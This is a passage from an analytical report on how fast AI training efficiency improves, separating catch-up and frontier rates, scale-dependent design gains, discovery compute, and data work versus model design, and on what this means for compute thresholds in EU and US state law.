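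Some of the support for 3 times a year is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources closely agree on 3 to 4 times a year: the 2024 study of pretraining loss, Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and *The Price of Progress* (2025). But *The Price of Progress* is about the cost of running models. It found that the price of a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, of which better algorithms contributed a factor of about 3. A developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so the agreement may be partly luck.

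The estimate also depends on the test used. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts the gain at roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times a year for predicting text and for general knowledge and science questions, but at more than 10 times for mathematics and coding. Developers have put a lot of post-training into those two subjects. Tuning models to the tests probably inflates the estimates a little, but it does not look like the main reason they are high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares benchmarks that leading companies advertise with ones they don't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the advertised set, equivalent to two to three months of normal progress, and the difference could easily have been chance.

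### Catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimates are of catch-up progress, rather than of how fast methods improve at the frontier. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Aaron Scher uses the term to mean how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls once somebody has shown that it's possible. A follower may have advantages that the leader lacked. It knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can often train on the leader's outputs.

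Scher combined Epoch's compute estimates with an index of ten averaged benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each score on the index, Scher took the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median line showed the compute needed to reach a given score falling 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores showed a 57-fold fall, which Scher rounds to 60. After also considering other evidence, Scher estimated a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

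A comparison of two Alibaba models makes this rate of progress more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year.

The lines are rough. At one score, the compute needed fell 2-fold a year, and at another it fell about 30,000-fold. The second line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less, by Epoch's estimate. The steep fall reflects how much compute xAI used, not a vastly better method invented in that week.

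A critic objected that such wasteful models were driving Scher's whole result. When Scher recalculated without Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the average dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections are harder to dismiss. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so part of the apparent saving in training compute comes from extra computing during use. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Still, the critic agreed that an estimate of 3 times a year is too low for catching up.

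Distillation explains part of the gap between frontier and catch-up rates. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes in the Epoch review, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model with 3% of its training compute. This apparent thirty-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Studies of the frontier therefore try to exclude distilled models, though developers rarely say which models are distilled. Including the known ones changed the *Rosetta Stone* estimate only slightly, from 6 times a year to 5.

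### A contest with a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids several of these problems. In this public contest, which began in 2024, programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Record holders publish their methods, running times and training curves, so outsiders can see exactly what changed from one record to the next, which they can almost never do with a commercial model.

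Contestants have cut the compute needed about 30-fold, almost entirely by using fewer operations. Getting more speed out of the same chips added only about 10%.

The 30-fold improvement works out to 1.6 times a year over the seven years since 2019, or more than 5 times a year over the roughly two years of the contest. The longer period is fairer, because the contest started from a GPT-2-style recipe and contestants could use everything researchers had published since 2019, including many ideas older than the contest.

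Even so, 1.6 is well below the other estimates, and much of the difference comes from the contest's rules. Contestants can't switch to better text, make the model much larger or copy a stronger one. Some tricks that work on the contest's tiny model may also fail on a big one. The speedrun is good evidence that people can keep finding savings in model design and training procedure. It is much less useful to a regulator assessing a frontier company, which can change everything at once.

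### Which rate to use for which decision

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) surveys the literature and reports published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The table below converts the main ones into two more practical numbers. The share assumes training compute grows 5 times a year, and I have left it blank where a rate does not describe the frontier.

| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency's share of growth | Time for compute needs to fall tenfold |
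|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Fixed loss and data, small model | 1.6 | – | 4.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | About 3 (1.5 to 64) | 41% | 25 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5 | 44% | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks, frontier models | 6 (1 to 50) | 53% | 15 months |
| Epoch AI review | Best guess, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | 59% | 12 months |
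| Scher, overall view | Catching up, including distillation | 20 (2 to 200) | – | 9 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Same | 57 | – | 7 months |

Estimating how long a threshold will keep covering a dangerous ability requires a catch-up rate. Suppose a model first shows that ability at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the three American states. If the compute needed to reproduce the ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, other developers could do so with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, after about two years. If it falls by a factor of 20, they could do so after nine months, which is less time than most legislatures need to amend a law. Barnett concludes that a regulator must keep lowering the threshold, and that eventually the necessary compute may be too small for anyone to monitor.

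The right catch-up rate also depends on which compute the law counts. The EU counts the larger model's compute towards a distilled model's total, so a rate that excludes distillation suits the EU better, at least where the developer knows how much compute the larger model used. The state laws have no such rule, so the full catch-up rate applies. The rate that excludes distillation also suits a developer without access to a stronger model's outputs.

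Forecasts of how capable the best models will be, or of how much of their improvement a compute count misses, should use the frontier rates. Epoch's rate of 10 is the most reasonable starting point because it includes post-training, but any forecast should also show the result for a rate of 3. A regulator worried about one ability should look for a rate measured on that ability, because coding has improved much faster than text prediction.

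Efficiency matters much less for predicting how many models will cross a fixed compute threshold. That number depends mainly on how much compute developers choose to use, and better methods reduce it only if developers respond by training with less compute.

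## Testing whether the know-how works without large compute

Know-how is hardest to oversee when it works without many chips. If a better training method helps only in very large runs, a compute threshold already covers most of the developers who benefit from it. If finding the method takes a great many chips, anyone who knows where the chips are can tell where new methods are likely to come from. In both cases, oversight of compute indirectly covers know-how, but it misses a method that takes little compute to find and works just as well in a small run.

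The largest known improvements help mainly in large training runs, but researchers developed many important ones with very little compute.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify which inventions account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablation experiments on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

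Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) had a compute multiplier of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order had one of 1.44. The largest multiplier, 1.87, came from moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gives a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

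The team could not test some improvements properly at this size, so they took estimates from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each token, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

That is about 290 times smaller than 22,000. To see whether larger runs could explain the gap, the team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

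loss = 1.9 + constant × (training compute)^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the floor. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so a transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. With these exponents, the transformer's compute multiplier nearly doubles for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. A transformer with four older components had an exponent of 0.089, which suggests that the choice of those components matters about as much at small sizes as at large ones.

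Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large training run in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers. The other big scale-dependent improvement was a change in the recommended split of extra compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model bigger. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. The two approaches perform about equally at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the second is 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

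All the improvements together come to about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. These two changes supply 10.4 of the doublings, or 88%.

The finding that the gain depends on scale is more robust than the estimate of the total. The largest transformer in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the six-operations rule, so the team extended its curves across a further 60,000-fold increase in compute. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. A more serious worry is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might outperform the one tested.

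James Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, August 2026) argues that the MIT team understated scale dependence by treating the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of 2. Tillman cites two studies that found the gain grows with compute. One estimated it at 7 for a run of 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 11,800-fold, much closer to 22,000, and the scale-dependent share to 97%.

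An earlier project that Epoch AI published also classified algorithms as compute-dependent or compute-independent, but its researchers didn't have enough compute to test a full mixture-of-experts design. Outside researchers therefore have the most difficulty testing the improvements that need to be tested at scale.

### How the choice of baseline changes the rate

If a method works better in larger runs, its measured efficiency can keep rising after everyone has stopped improving it. Suppose a developer trains one mixture-of-experts transformer a year with exactly the same method, and uses ten times as much compute each time. The multipliers might look like this:

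| Year | Training compute | Multiplier compared with an LSTM | Multiplier compared with an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²¹ FLOP | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 10²² FLOP | 200 | 2 |
| 3 | 10²³ FLOP | 400 | 2 |

The efficiency of these models appears to double every year when they are compared with LSTMs, but shows no improvement when they are compared with ordinary transformers. Both measurements are correct, and the developer has invented nothing since the first year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if compute grew at closer to the historical rate, the apparent gain would be 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% relative to transformers.

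This affects how to read the growth-accounting estimates, since some of the gains they attribute to better methods appeared only because compute was growing. Using an earlier version of the MIT paper, Tillman compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025, with actual compute growth, to a 155-fold gain if every training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed size, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so progress since then at that size looks even slower.

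Estimates from inside AI companies are probably less distorted. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a second Forethought article, asks whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. A high measured rate of algorithmic progress makes this look more likely, so it matters whether growing compute has inflated the rate. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress in roughly this way, and illustrates it with invented numbers:

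1. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026, it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and new methods.
2. It uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to work out what they would have needed to match the new model. The answer is 10²⁶ FLOP.
3. It divides 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ and reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3.

The company would remove the effect of the larger run by testing its 2026 methods at the old size, 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain would be a factor of 2.5. The correction is modest because the company updates its baseline every year, so only one year's growth in compute can inflate the result, compared with more than a decade's growth when the baseline is the methods of 2012.

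The argument is sound if companies measure this way, but outsiders can't tell whether they do or how large the correction would be with real numbers. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and Tillman again discuss how AI companies hold the data that would settle the matter. A regulator who asks a developer for its yearly efficiency gain should therefore ask for the figure at both the new training size and the old one.

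### What scale dependence means for a threshold

Tillman concludes that a firm cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual estimates suggest, which weakens the case for also restricting algorithmic research. But Tillman also concludes that governments will struggle to stop people from finding better algorithms if training runs keep growing, because the benefits become more obvious as runs get larger. For example, if nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. Larger runs may also make new methods worth using.

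This suggests that a secret method may not stay exclusive for long among companies that all have huge amounts of compute. A company without that compute may know the method and still get little from it. For example, the Chinchilla advice fits in a sentence and has been public since 2022, but it is almost no use to someone training at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Because of scale dependence, the compute needed for a given ability should also fall more slowly the smaller it gets. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design has a multiplier of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 at 10²⁰. It would cut a 10²⁵ FLOP training run to 2.5 × 10²⁴, but a 10²⁰ FLOP run only to about 9 × 10¹⁹. Applying the frontier rate year after year is therefore likely to give too early a date for when a dangerous model will need only a handful of chips.

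But a developer just below a legal threshold still works at a large scale. At 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold, it has several hundred times the compute of the 2023 run in the MIT calculation and can expect most of the benefit from any method that works at the frontier. The fast catch-up among recent models is a reason not to count on much protection below the threshold. The MIT experiments did not cover distillation or training after pretraining, and both probably contribute to catch-up. Tillman suspects that reinforcement learning also works better on larger models, but no one has measured this cleanly.

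### How many chips it takes to find an improvement

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute it takes to discover algorithmic improvements. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including ones inherited from earlier models in the two families. Both models were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail.

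For each improvement, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. Nine of the 36 improvements used a negligible amount. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some improvements need a lot of hardware for only a short time. ZeRO, a way of dividing the memory used in training among many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop but needed hardware as fast as about 50 Nvidia H100s.

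Barnett found that even a strict limit, set at either the training compute of GPT-2 or eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of these projects. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of work.

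The transformer was among the discoveries that needed little compute. All the models in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s at their rated speed could perform in about an hour and a half. So a small laboratory could have tested the improvement that accounts for most of the gain in the MIT study. The two studies are compatible because the MIT study measures how much a method helps in a large run, while the other measures how much compute its inventors used to develop it.

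Barnett's estimates leave out a good deal of computing:

- **Failed experiments.** Papers mostly report what worked. The ideas that researchers tried and dropped could have used far more compute.
- **Later tests at scale.** A developer needs to know that a method still works in a much larger run before risking an expensive model on it. Only some of the papers include such tests.
- **Earlier research.** Each estimate covers one paper and not the work that led to it.
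- **Closed laboratories.** Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic may have unpublished methods that took much more compute to develop.
- **Post-training.** The study covers only pretraining.

The missing tests at scale matter most here, because a scale-dependent method may look useless in a small experiment, and some could even make a small model worse and a large one better. A laboratory with eight chips could invent such a method and then discard it. The count of 36 also weights every improvement equally, so "half the improvements" does not mean half the progress.

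However, this estimate omits how the researchers could have adapted to a cap. They were not trying to save compute, and could have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner, so a cap might have blocked fewer than half.

The compute used for discovery is also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year among projects that used more than a negligible amount. If that continued until 2028, the median project would use 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might slow progress, but a typical project would still be below every threshold now in law.

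### How experiments turn hardware into know-how

The computing missing from published papers is easier to see in company spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for Epoch AI how much of their research and development (R&D) computing three companies used to train the models they released:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share used for final training runs |
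|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute and matched it to spending from one quarter before release, since companies pay for the work before releasing the model. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

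The best current estimate is that final training runs account for between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute spending. The figure for MiniMax is the least certain, because much of it depends on one video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. All three figures are more than a year old.

A final training run's share of FLOP can be larger than its share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for the next job. Suppose a company uses 10% of its budget on a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and its chips do half as much work per dollar in the rest of its research. The other 90% then pays for 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the final run still accounts for only 18% of the total operations.

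Newer disclosures don't show how compute is split between experiments and final training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026 about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety work and 12% to research led by AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total cloud computing bill at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, so experiments may now cost far more than in the year the 9.6% figure covers.

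Companies spend money on computing hardware to run experiments that produce know-how. For example, a company might rent chips for a month to compare 50 versions of a training method. By the end, it has a written record of which version works best, and perhaps a researcher with a better sense of what to try next. Only the winning version is used in the next model, where it raises compute efficiency. Most of the cost of that improvement was the chips used to find it.

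GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. Its reason is that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Researchers and chips are partial substitutes in this work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

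software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Under this equation, ten times the R&D compute with the same labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and ten times the labour with the same compute makes it 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, so these figures are illustrative. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli uses the model to question that estimate. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli takes this as a reason to regulate R&D compute.

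Current thresholds largely miss that compute because they apply to one model at a time. Compute used for an experiment on a small test model doesn't count toward the large model's total under the state laws, and probably doesn't under the EU's rules either. MiniMax's 22.6% comes to about $32 million. At mid-range values from Denain and Wu for chip prices and efficiency, that buys only a little over 10²⁵ FLOP, which MiniMax divided among several models. A company can therefore probably spend $141 million a year on R&D computing, most of it to learn what works, without ever training a model that crosses the EU's threshold.

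## Separating data work from model design

AI companies run experiments on training data as well as on model designs, and growth accounting attributes the gains from both to better methods. But a better design often helps more in large training runs, while a better filter for web text helps most in small ones, which no compute threshold covers.

### How a team turns raw text into training data

Most public datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. One widely used copy holds 240 trillion tokens, much of it junk. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a team works through such material. It documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, and comes with all the data and code.

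Data work begins with extracting readable text from web pages and other files. The Olmo team used its own software to convert academic PDFs to plain text, which yielded 640 billion tokens in documents longer than 8,000 tokens. A model needs long documents like these to learn to handle long inputs. The team then removed duplicates across trillions of tokens. Both steps are mostly engineering, and good public tools exist for them.

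Quality filtering removes most raw web text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied standard filters to a sample of Common Crawl. Keeping only English text left 28% of it, and a full set of simple rules left 13%. After de-duplication and a quality classifier, 2.1% remained. The classifier is a small program that learns from examples to tell good documents from ordinary ones, so someone has to choose the good examples. For DCLM, a leading public dataset, researchers tried several sets and chose a mix of model-written answers and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. An Apple study, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), observes that definitions of quality rest largely on researchers' intuition.

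The next step is mixing, which means deciding how much of each kind of text to use. The Olmo team sorted web pages into 24 topics, trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture. It contained much more science and software than the web does. The team also repeated good text. In one example, they dropped the worst 40% of a topic and used the best 5% seven times. The best mixture depended on which benchmarks the team chose to optimise, and favouring mathematics, code or general questions led to three different mixtures.

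Developers also use existing models to rewrite text or produce new material. The Olmo team had Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrite web pages about mathematics, which produced 5.6 billion tokens. Adding them in a short test run raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by 18.5 points. About 57% of the 100 billion tokens used in a late stage of Olmo 3's pretraining were synthetic. But synthetic text doesn't always help. The team tested five kinds from one Nvidia collection and rejected four because they did worse than natural text.

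Reinforcement learning requires tasks instead of documents. Each task has a problem, a way to check the result, and often a simulated setting to work in. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) describes practice environments that copy sites such as Airbnb and Amazon down to the pixel. The model learns nothing from a task if it never succeeds, because it never receives a reward, so designers have to match the difficulty to the model.

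Unpublished skill matters most in deciding what counts as good text, which benchmarks to aim for, which sources to test and which tasks to build. For mathematics alone, the Olmo team considered 25 sources, tested them in 80 short training runs and kept five. A rival who copied the final dataset would benefit from those 80 runs but would not know what to try next.

### Crossing old and new data with old and new models

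A model from 2025 usually has both a better design and better data than one from 2019, so comparing the two cannot show which mattered more. In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that separates the two effects. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe, covering the design and the training method, and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which uses much more sophisticated filtering. They then trained models with every combination of recipe and dataset.

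A small grid with invented benchmark scores shows the idea:

| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 30 | 40 |
| 2025 recipe | 34 | 44 |

Better data adds 10 points with either recipe, and the better recipe adds 4 points with either dataset, so the two effects are independent. If the bottom-right score were 52, the better recipe and the better data would each increase the other's effect, and there would be no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

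Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. They could not use pretraining loss, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. They trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best split between model size and amount of text at each budget. To get a compute multiplier, they found the least compute the newer recipe or dataset needed to match a score the older one had reached.

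At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, or a 1.51-fold efficiency gain a year. Six years of better recipes gave a multiplier of 3.7, or a 1.24-fold gain a year.

The gains from data and models overlap more than these figures suggest. Multiplying them gives about a 44-fold improvement, but Patel and Han report that moving from the 2019 data and recipe to the 2025 versions improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. If each separate gain is measured from the 2019 pair, data accounts for 92% of the doublings in efficiency when the data is improved first, and 52% when the recipe is improved first. Data therefore provided at least half of the improvement on this test, but "three times as much as models" is too precise.

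Patel and Han conclude that interaction is minor, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the full grid. But they trained each combination only once, so the other 12% mixes interaction with chance. Some results look odd. The Pile, a large dataset from 2020, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because its patents, code and legal opinions are little help with everyday multiple-choice questions. One later recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget. The team carefully tuned only the learning rate, which may have put some recipes at a disadvantage.

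The study's biggest limitation is its scale. Its largest runs used a millionth of the compute at the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Many advances in model design since 2019 stop large runs from breaking down or make them affordable, and a small experiment captures almost none of that benefit. The study also leaves out synthetic data, expert-written answers and everything companies keep secret. Most of its datasets are different selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed stock of text.

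### Changing only the data in larger runs

The Apple study provides better evidence on scale. It trained more than 500 models with up to about 10²² FLOP and varied only how the text was chosen. Its method ranks web documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions. A model trained on the unfiltered collection needed 4.7 times as much compute to match one trained on text chosen this way. Compared with DCLM's filter, the multiplier was 1.8 in one collection of web text and 2.5 in another.

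The benefit varied widely between tasks. It was 10.4-fold for simple science questions, where the useful facts are in particular documents, and 1.8-fold for working out what pronouns refer to, a skill a model can learn from almost any text. Targeting ten standard benchmarks also made the models slightly worse than DCLM's on other tests. A single multiplier for "better data" therefore means little unless we state which ability it applies to.

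*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) compared nine public datasets using one fixed training method. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with about 10²² FLOP, averaged 60% across 11 tests when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 67% when trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ. With 70% less compute, the FineWeb-Edu model still averaged 57%, so changing the dataset raised the score more than roughly tripling the compute did.

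But small experiments can lead developers to choose the wrong dataset. MixtureVitae, which includes many instructions and reasoning problems, ranked eighth of nine datasets with the smallest model and fourth with the largest. Almost all of its success at larger scale came from two benchmarks where this kind of material helps. A developer who ran only small experiments might have rejected it.

The value of filtering also falls as compute grows. In the Apple study, the best share of text to keep rose from about 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³, following the approximate rule:

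best share to keep (%) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × (training compute)^0.25

If the rule is extended far beyond the experiments, it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. That extension is very uncertain, and according to the paper, another curve might fit better at extreme scales. The shift was also much slower in experiments that kept a model's size fixed and trained it on increasing amounts of text, as commercial developers often do.

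Mohri and colleagues put the crossover much higher, at about 10³⁰ FLOP for all of Common Crawl. They started from raw web text, while the Apple team's text had already passed basic cleaning. When trained on small samples, their larger models eventually did best with no filter, and could even benefit from documents with the words in random order. For their smallest model, unfiltered training never matched filtered training. *Introspective X Training* (2026) similarly reports that training only on the best-rated text hurt results above about 10²¹ FLOP, apparently because the model saw the same documents too often. Labelling text by quality and keeping the weaker material worked better.

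So a developer with little compute has the most to gain from good filtering, and anyone can get at least part of that gain by downloading a filtered public dataset. Unlike the scale-dependent designs in the previous section, filtering helps even at compute levels well below a threshold.

Some data work keeps its value in large runs. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data that helps a model reach the same result sooner from data that raises the best result it can reach. If the original mixture already matches the tasks the developer cares about, training on it for long enough gives the best attainable model, and cleverer selection can only save time. Data work produces lasting gains only when the mixture doesn't match those tasks and better data can correct the mismatch. In one case where the mixture already matched, five methods for choosing a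 mixture produced almost the same average error as using equal shares.

A developer without a time-saving data filter can compensate by using more compute, but training longer on the same text may never make up for missing examples of a skill. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability should therefore pay more attention to data that targets it than to general improvements in filtering.

### How much "algorithmic" progress is really data progress

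Millidge proposed this kind of crossed experiment a year before Patel and Han published theirs, and strongly expected data to matter more than model design. Millidge argues that Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better because Alibaba trained it on text chosen or written to teach the skills that people measure. Millidge therefore considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the gains that compute does not explain. The essay compares the newer models to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam, and Millidge acknowledges that the argument rests more on experience in the field than on detailed evidence.

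The best reply is that model design made the larger runs possible. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens is useless to a team whose training run collapses halfway through. Better designs also become more valuable with scale, while filtering becomes less so, and a ratio measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP should therefore overstate the importance of filtering at the frontier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which took its estimate for better data from other studies, describes the differences between most datasets as moderate, though it allows, citing Patel and Han, that newer ones could matter more.

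The MIT team, however, was trying to explain progress in predicting text, while Patel and Han measured how well models answer questions. Developers choose data largely to improve those answers, so the large gain Patel and Han found is not surprising. In the review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho doubts that either data or scale-dependent designs alone can explain the measured pace of progress, but notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than designs that need larger training runs to show their benefits.

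Data work probably contributes more to capability than model design below the legal compute thresholds, but it is uncertain which contributes more above them. Nobody has published a crossed experiment near 10²⁵ FLOP, and one would be very expensive. It would also have to include post-training, where designing tasks is both data work and a large part of the training method.

### What a regulator could see of data work

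Some data work can be tracked through payments. Millidge put the 2025 revenue of two labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers. According to Epoch AI's review, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. A regulator could ask developers for their data spending or approach the suppliers directly. An order for thousands of expert-written biology problems would be an early sign of what a developer wants its next model to do.

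| Record | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on data | How heavily a developer relies on bought answers and tasks | Free sources, filters built in-house, and whether the money was well spent |
| Suppliers' orders | Which skills a developer is paying experts to teach | Tasks and synthetic text that the developer makes itself |
| Public summary of training content | The main sources | How the developer filtered, mixed and repeated them |
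| Detailed technical documentation | Sources, filters and proportions | Failed experiments, and how much each choice helped |
| The dataset itself | Every document | How capable the model will be |

Work that takes little compute is the hardest to detect with a compute threshold. Even if the Olmo team had used its larger, 32-billion-parameter model for all 80 of its mathematics tests, the tests would have taken only about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 2% of the EU's threshold. The final pretraining run took about 10²⁴ FLOP, also well below the threshold. The finished model scored close to Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba had trained on about six times as many tokens. Part of Olmo 3's data came from stronger models, including reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, so some of the saving in training comes from distillation.

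Olmo 3 also shows how useful good documentation can be. Its inventory for the late pretraining stage lists 24 sources, gives the number of tokens available and used for each, and marks which are synthetic. An official could quickly see from it that about a fifth of the material was synthetic mathematics.

Even a complete list of documents would be a poor guide to capability. In the Apple study, two selection methods shared only 32% of their top documents, yet produced models with nearly identical average scores. One of those methods shared 47% of its top documents with a third method, but their models had different strengths. Legal status is also a poor guide. Of the three openly licensed datasets that Nezhurina and colleagues tested, two did worse than all the conventional ones and one came close to a strong competitor.

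A more informative disclosure would be the result of a fixed-compute comparison, stated as how much more compute a model trained on last year's data would have needed to match one trained on this year's on a given set of tests. Large developers probably run such comparisons already, since they need them to choose their data. The result would show the size of the improvement without revealing the filter, although the developer could still choose tests that make the improvement look small.

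## Measuring the gains made after pretraining

Pretraining loss describes a model before any post-training, so it can serve as a baseline for measuring what post-training adds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models tested straight after pretraining do about equally well when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size and in the amount of text they were trained on. If a finished product does far better on benchmarks than its pretraining loss would predict, it probably gained the extra ability after pretraining.

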